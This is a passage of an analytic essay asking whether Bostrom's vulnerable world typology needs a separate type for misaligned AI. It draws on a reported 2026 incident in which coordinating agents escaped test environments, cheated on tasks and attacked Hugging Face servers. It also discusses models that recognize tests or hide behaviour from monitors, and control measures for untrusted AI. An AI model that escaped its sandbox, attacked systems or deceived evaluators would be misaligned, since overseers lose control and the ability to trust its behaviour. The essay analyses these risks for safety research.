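The episode matters for the typology because it makes two of the earlier possibilities more concrete. The first was that a model might be harmless except in an unusual situation, and that something might put many copies in that situation on the same day. OpenAI did this by accident when it gave many agents impossible tasks at once. The second was that we might count coordinated copies as one actor, as Salib and Goldstein suggest for copies with identical goals. The July agents fit this description only loosely, because they had different tasks and sometimes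 obstructed each other. But a single discovery led hundreds of them to turn to the same target in one morning. In Bostrom's easy-nukes world, by contrast, a person who works out how to destroy a city does not gain hundreds of helpers by doing so.

### Other incidents and the size of the harm

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, with agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also built improvised message boards, so the behavior is less likely to be peculiar to one model.

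When an agent cheats on a task, it was still pursuing the result somebody asked for, which suggests a tool that took its assignment too far. Escaping from a test environment suggests that the agent was an actor in its own right, to the extent that it understood the restriction and planned a way around it. The short descriptions of Anthropic's cases do not show whether the agents were tools or actors, or whether any of them had a goal that outlasted its task. METR wants companies to log such incidents and to have the most serious ones investigated, including the "motives" behind them and how training produced those motives.

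The damage in July was serious for Hugging Face but tiny by the standards of the vulnerable world hypothesis. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private collections of code and saw a limited amount of internal data. Nobody is known to have been hurt. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and it is good evidence that AI agents can organize a large attack that no human ordered. It is much weaker evidence that they would continue an attack that would cause mass death, since one agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines and another vetoed the email to the dataset's owner. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not let them investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances.

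## Whether a further type would do any work

Even if AI agents are actors to a considerable degree, as the July 2026 attack suggests, Bostrom's typology might not need a new type for them. Critch and Russell (2023) think a taxonomy is useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. In *TASRA*, they give the example of sorting AI harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would classify every harm without teaching anyone anything.

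By that standard, a fifth type of vulnerability should cover some case that the existing four miss, and it should differ from them in how people could close the vulnerability. It should also exclude cases that the existing types already cover. Critch and Russell don't require this, but without it a new type could cover the missed cases just by being very broad.

### Missed cases and double counting

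The candidate type covers any technology that by default becomes an actor able and motivated to devastate civilization. It adds little coverage, because developers' honest mistakes already fit Type-0 and races between developers fit Type-2a. The clearest gap in the typology is a fully coordinated world that knowingly gambles and loses. The candidate would cover such a gamble on AI, but not one on a reactor with a known chance of igniting the atmosphere, so it would fill only part of the gap, and mostly by accident.

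The candidate also routinely overlaps with the existing types, but this does little harm if the purpose is to choose precautions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes its four risk areas as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. When a case belongs to two areas, the paper generally recommends the precautions for both.

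Overlap matters more when people add up risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the following five years. If nobody took new precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 per cent from dangerous AI capabilities and 21 per cent from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. A catastrophe could be as small as a million deaths, far below Bostrom's threshold. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 38 per cent if the two dangers were independent, but about 21.5 per cent if both figures described the same events. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories, and they warn against combining the figures.

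A new type beside Type-2a would cause the same difficulty, because a race that ended with a misaligned agent would belong to both types. One could limit the new type to cases in which the developers were careful, well coordinated and mistaken, but Type-0 covers almost exactly those cases.

### Restricting AI and changing its motives

The remaining test is whether different types call for different remedies, and Bostrom's own types do quite well on it. Preventive policing is the main answer to Type-1, because somebody has to intercept every bomb-maker. Type-2a requires global governance, since a state that controls its own citizens perfectly may still attack its neighbour. Under Type-2b, states have to agree on rules, but they can often punish offenders afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Bostrom also considers two other routes to stabilization, restricting technology and changing people's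 motives, and thinks both have limited promise. He did not apply the four routes to misaligned AI. If they work on it much as they work on one of the existing types, there is less reason to give it a type of its own.

Bostrom thinks stopping all invention would be so harmful that it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. He prefers narrower limits, such as discouraging research into laser isotope separation, which could make uranium easier to enrich. He also recommends developing protective technologies before the dangers they guard against. Delaying a dangerous technology by even a month could matter if it would pose a significant risk every month until defences are ready.

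Developers could apply the same ideas to AI by holding off on agents with open-ended goals, or by improving their monitoring before giving agents control of power grids. This hardly distinguishes AI from uranium or pathogens, where limits also delay the danger and become harder to maintain as the dangerous thing becomes easier to make.

Changing motives is more distinctive. For some Type-1 vulnerabilities, one remaining destructive person would be enough to cause disaster, so the apocalyptic residual would have to shrink to zero. Bostrom finds it difficult to imagine this without "radically re-engineering human nature on a fully global scale". Greater altruism would not help much with Type-2b either. Suppose half the world will take a damaging action if it saves them at least 1 per cent of their income, and a moral revival raises the saving they require to 2 per cent. The revival prevents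 disaster only if the actual saving is between 1 and 2 per cent.

An AI system's motives, by contrast, come from training, which its developers control and can repeat. They can test one copy, change the training and test again before anyone relies on the system, and a successful change reaches every later copy. Shah and colleagues make this their first line of defence against misalignment. They want to use AI to improve human oversight, train the system with that oversight, and find out which situations need more of it. Alignment work aims directly at changing motives, which Bostrom considers a weak remedy for people.

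Bostrom does describe one human case that is closer to AI. When a dangerous biological technique is new, perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it, and closer screening of job applicants could noticeably reduce the risk for a few years. An AI developer is in a similar position to the head of that laboratory, but it also shapes the systems it screens.

However, it is hard to know whether the training has worked. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as systems become more capable than their supervisors. They also warn that if developers train a system on a monitor's findings, the system may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Developers also have to succeed with every new model, because each time training could produce a dangerous goal.

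The experts in the survey did not seem to think that misaligned AI would be unusually easy to deal with. They expected practical, cost-effective precautions to reduce the chance of catastrophe from it by 8 percentage points, to 9 per cent, compared with a 9-point reduction for weapons and cyberattacks. However, Saeri and colleagues asked about precautions of every kind, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training.

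Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment without this effect is possible in principle. For example, a system that reliably does what its user wants could be more helpful to a user who wants a pathogen. If they are right, the same measure could make misaligned AI less likely and a Type-1 vulnerability worse. Putting misaligned agents in the apocalyptic residual with human terrorists would hide this conflict between reducing misalignment and preventing misuse, which is a good reason to keep them separate.

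The need for alignment is a weaker reason to separate misaligned AI from Type-0. Someone who regards the AI as a defective device can describe alignment as the repair of a hidden defect, much as better calculations could have corrected the predicted yield of Castle Bravo. But Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without knowing it, because testing is not equally effective for both. They expect ordinary safety engineering to work against mistakes, since there is no adversary. A misaligned system might recognize a test and behave well until it is over, whereas the lithium-7 that raised Castle Bravo's yield behaves the same whether or not physicists are measuring it.

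So the remedy does differ, but how much depends on the system. If an AI can't recognize a test, or would not change its behaviour if it did, developers can test it much as they would test a bridge. The more an AI is an actor, able to recognize tests and inclined to behave differently in them, the less developers can rely on a good test result.

### Policing and governing AI agents

Bostrom says the feasibility of preventive policing depends on how long the preparations for a dangerous act take, how visible they are, and whether the police can distinguish them from innocent activity. His High-tech Panopticon would not need to break encryption, because it could record everything people typed or had on their screens. An AI agent needs neither a keyboard nor a screen, so the grid agent could copy itself to rented servers without appearing on camera, although the cameras would record the contractors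 changing the locks.

In other respects an AI agent is easier to police than a person. Its developers can record its commands and restrict what it can reach. In case training fails, Shah and colleagues propose a second line of defence that treats the AI as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be working against the company, and combines access controls with constant monitoring. This is a form of preventive policing, and like Bostrom's it would have to be ready in advance. Bostrom warns that a danger could be used within hours or days of its discovery. The attack on Hugging Face also spread among the agents within hours.

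The Panopticon's policing might also be part of the problem, because it relies on AI to help watch both the public and the officers. If those AI systems were misaligned agents, the surveillance meant to protect civilization would let them watch almost everyone. Bostrom discusses the danger that a despot might take over such a system, but not the danger that the system might have goals of its own.

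Global governance would help most with races. Bostrom says that once it exists, the safe first strike problem has a trivial solution, since a global authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. A similar authority could stop companies and states from rushing out unsafe AI. Bostrom says it should have the power to regulate development races and the deployment of potential black-ball technologies.

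A ban on destructive use would be enough in the nuclear case but not for misaligned AI, because no state would be using the AI destructively. The authority would have to decide beforehand which systems were safe to run, and its inspectors would have the same problem with tests as the developers.

### A well-governed world that makes a mistake

Suppose a world with perfect policing and global governance studies an AI system for ten years, with no competitive pressure to launch it. The system passes every test, and people launch it. They then discover that it had behaved well only because it recognized the tests. Policing in Bostrom's sense prevents highly illegal acts, and global governance resolves conflicts between states, so neither would have prevented a legal launch that the states agreed on.

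The world's institutions would still have done some good. Bostrom notes that caution helps with a Type-0 vulnerability only if incautious actors do not follow the first careful one, and a world authority could hold them back. After the launch, strong policing might also contain a misaligned agent before it gained much power, because a misaligned AI may leave people time to respond. No police force could stop strange matter from spreading once a strangelet experiment had gone wrong.

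Stronger institutions could also make matters worse. In a note, Bostrom says that world leaders with vast powers of surveillance might be more prone to foolish decisions that increase Type-0 vulnerabilities, though they might also be less prone to them. A unified world might run the same AI system everywhere, in which case one mistake would affect everybody.

None of this requires a fifth type, because the typology already has a place for a disaster that good institutions might fail to prevent. A well-governed world could also build the accelerator that produces strangelets. Bostrom claims only that policing and governance together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities". His main discussion of them covers Types 1, 2a and 2b, and Type-0 appears only in that note.

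The possibility does affect what follows from the hypothesis. Suppose some technology would devastate civilization whether or not the world left the semi-anarchic default condition. The hypothesis would still be true, because devastation would be extremely likely in a world that stayed in that condition, but leaving it would not make the world safe.

Bostrom says that the strength of the reason to favour comprehensive surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. It would be more accurate to count only the vulnerabilities that those measures could close. Suppose, for illustration, that the hypothesis has a 50 per cent chance of being true, but two-fifths of that chance comes from mistakes that a well-governed world would make too. The relevant probability is then 30 per cent. One could avoid this correction by saying that the world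 has "sufficiently" left the default condition only if it has done enough to prevent the disaster, but then the hypothesis would be no guide to what the world needs to change.

### What other classifications are for

Other researchers who classify AI risks have also had to decide whether an AI that pursues its own goals needs a separate category. Their answers depend largely on what the classification is for.

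People who classify risks to guide prevention usually give misaligned AI its own type. Shah and colleagues group together risks that call for similar precautions. In misuse, a user deliberately causes harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without realizing it. Their example is an AI agent that burns out a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. A fourth area, structural risk, covers harms for which no single agent is at fault. Under this scheme, the saboteur's grid would be misuse, the misaligned grid agent would be misalignment, and the faulty grid would be a mistake.

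The difference between the last two depends on what the AI knows, and Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to include an AI with an "instinctive" bias from training and one that has learned to believe its developers are wrong about which actions are harmful. This broad usage lets them choose precautions without first settling whether machines have beliefs in the full human sense. It also makes their category wider than Type-3, which requires an actor with a motive. They leave goal drift and the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, so their scope excludes some of the cases that most interest people who want a new type.

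In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort disasters by how powerful the AI is and where the agency lies. They say the location of agency shows whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. They regard faults in a system's emerging agency as human error, but consider the system an autonomous agent once it has a model of itself and final goals. Even so, they discuss the standard misaligned AI under the interaction between human and AI agency. They would blame its actions on safety researchers or on a lack of safety research, so giving the AI a separate category does not commit them to holding it responsible.

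A 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI likewise lists loss of control as one of four main risk types, alongside misuse, accident and systemic risk, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The framework is a guide to managing risks from general-purpose AI, so separating an AI that escapes control from one that merely fails also serves a practical purpose there.

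Critch and Russell instead sort cases by accountability, using a decision tree that first separates those with no clearly accountable creator, then divides the rest by whether the creators expected a major impact, expected substantial risk, intended harm, or acted for a state. None of the six resulting types is specifically for an AI acting on its own goals. The grid agent would probably go under "worse than expected", because its company expected a large effect and little harm. If the company had foreseen the danger and launched the agent for profit anyway, the case would be "willful indifference". Critch and Russell want to know whose conduct might be changed by policy, so they have little use for a category that identifies only the AI.

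Saeri and colleagues combine the two approaches. They include AI misalignment among their 24 risks, but when they asked experts who was responsible for addressing each risk, the choices were all human roles and institutions. This is consistent, because an AI system can cause a danger without being a sensible candidate for reducing it. The experts gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

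The MIT AI Risk Repository has yet another purpose, which is to help people compare existing lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Where the descriptions were clear enough, they recorded whether a human or an AI caused the risk. They attributed 42 per cent to AI and 38 per cent to humans. The other 21 per cent arose from interactions between the two or had no clear cause. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

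These percentages describe how people write about AI risks. The repository does not measure how likely or severe the risks are, so the percentages don't show that AI causes 42 per cent of the harm. Slattery and colleagues concede that choosing between human and AI is a simplification, since many risks come from both. The repository separately classifies risks by subject, and one subject is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* includes in this subject misaligned behaviour that humans introduced during development. So misaligned AI can have its own heading in the repository without anyone settling who caused it.

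| Classification | Purpose | Likely place of the grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | To group risks that need similar precautions | Misalignment |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | To show where to aim prevention | Non-aligned AI |
| Critch and Russell | To identify whose actions led to the harm | Worse than expected |
| Slattery and colleagues | To compare existing lists of risks | AI as the cause, pursuing its own goals |

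Bostrom instead wants to show what in the present world order leaves civilization exposed, and he traces the exposure to two gaps, one in preventive policing and one in global governance. For that purpose, a misaligned AI would have to be more than an unusual kind of culprit to justify a new type. The best argument for a new type would be that it reveals a third gap, which is that people have no reliable way to check what a machine will pursue before they give it power. Policing and governance would not automatically close this gap. But someone could reply that it is only one instance of a more general inability to foresee what inventions will do, which Type-0 already covers.

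### Several causes and no single culprit

Another objection to adding types is that one disaster can have many causes. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that accidents typically combine weak regulation, short-sighted management, programming errors and operator mistakes. They still think most accidents have a main contributor, and that prevention should focus on it. Yet their own example, a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car, shows how hard it can be to choose one. They use it to illustrate human error, because the safety driver was not watching the road, but later say that the car clearly needs to get better at recognizing pedestrians.

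A single plan can also combine these causes. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it steal a copy of itself, which is both misuse and misalignment. Under an expanded typology, a disaster that began this way might be Type-1 because of the accomplice, Type-2a because of the race that led to the AI's release, and Type-3 because of the AI's goal. The three labels would be informative together, but any one of them alone would leave out most of the explanation.

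Structural accounts go further by explaining harm without looking for a culprit. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems and that could not have been prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. In the "flash crash" of 2010, as Critch and Russell describe it, interactions among many companies' trading algorithms took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the American stock market within minutes. People reversed the damage, but asking which algorithm had meant to cause it would not have helped much.

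Critch and Russell also tell a longer story about a "production web". Companies adopt AI management software because it makes them faster and cheaper, and those that keep human managers fall behind. Eventually, fully automated companies supply one another with materials, machines, transport and electricity, and no longer need human workers or customers. Each pursues a mixture of profit, size and market share that its software learned by imitating human executives. By the time people realize the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on the companies too heavily to switch them off easily.

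No agent in this story has to resemble the grid agent, and retraining one company's software would only let its competitors overtake it. A new type for misaligned agents could therefore lead analysts to look for a machine with a bad goal when the danger came from competition among many machines with fairly ordinary goals. Analysts may already be neglecting such cases, since Slattery and colleagues found risks from interactions between AI systems in only 7 per cent of the frameworks they reviewed.

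The structural criticism weakens Bostrom's typology less than it would a simple list of culprits, because both forms of Type-2 depend on the incentives in a situation and hardly at all on who is in it. The production web fits Type-2b quite well at first, when thousands of managers each automate a little more to save money. It is harder to classify once the managers have gone. Either the automated companies have become the "great many actors" that Type-2b requires, or the managers' earlier choices still determine the type. Explaining the disaster by competitive pressure avoids this question, because the pressure was the same before and after the managers left.

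But structural accounts are less useful when the outcome depends mostly on one system's goals. Nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of the same model, so training that model differently might well have prevented the attack. If so, the attack would count as misalignment by Shah and colleagues' definition, however much the agents influenced one another on the message board. "Structural risk" is also a poor guide to remedies, because it covers many different problems that often need separate solutions. Shah and colleagues leave these risks out of their plan partly for this reason, and partly because an AI developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions.
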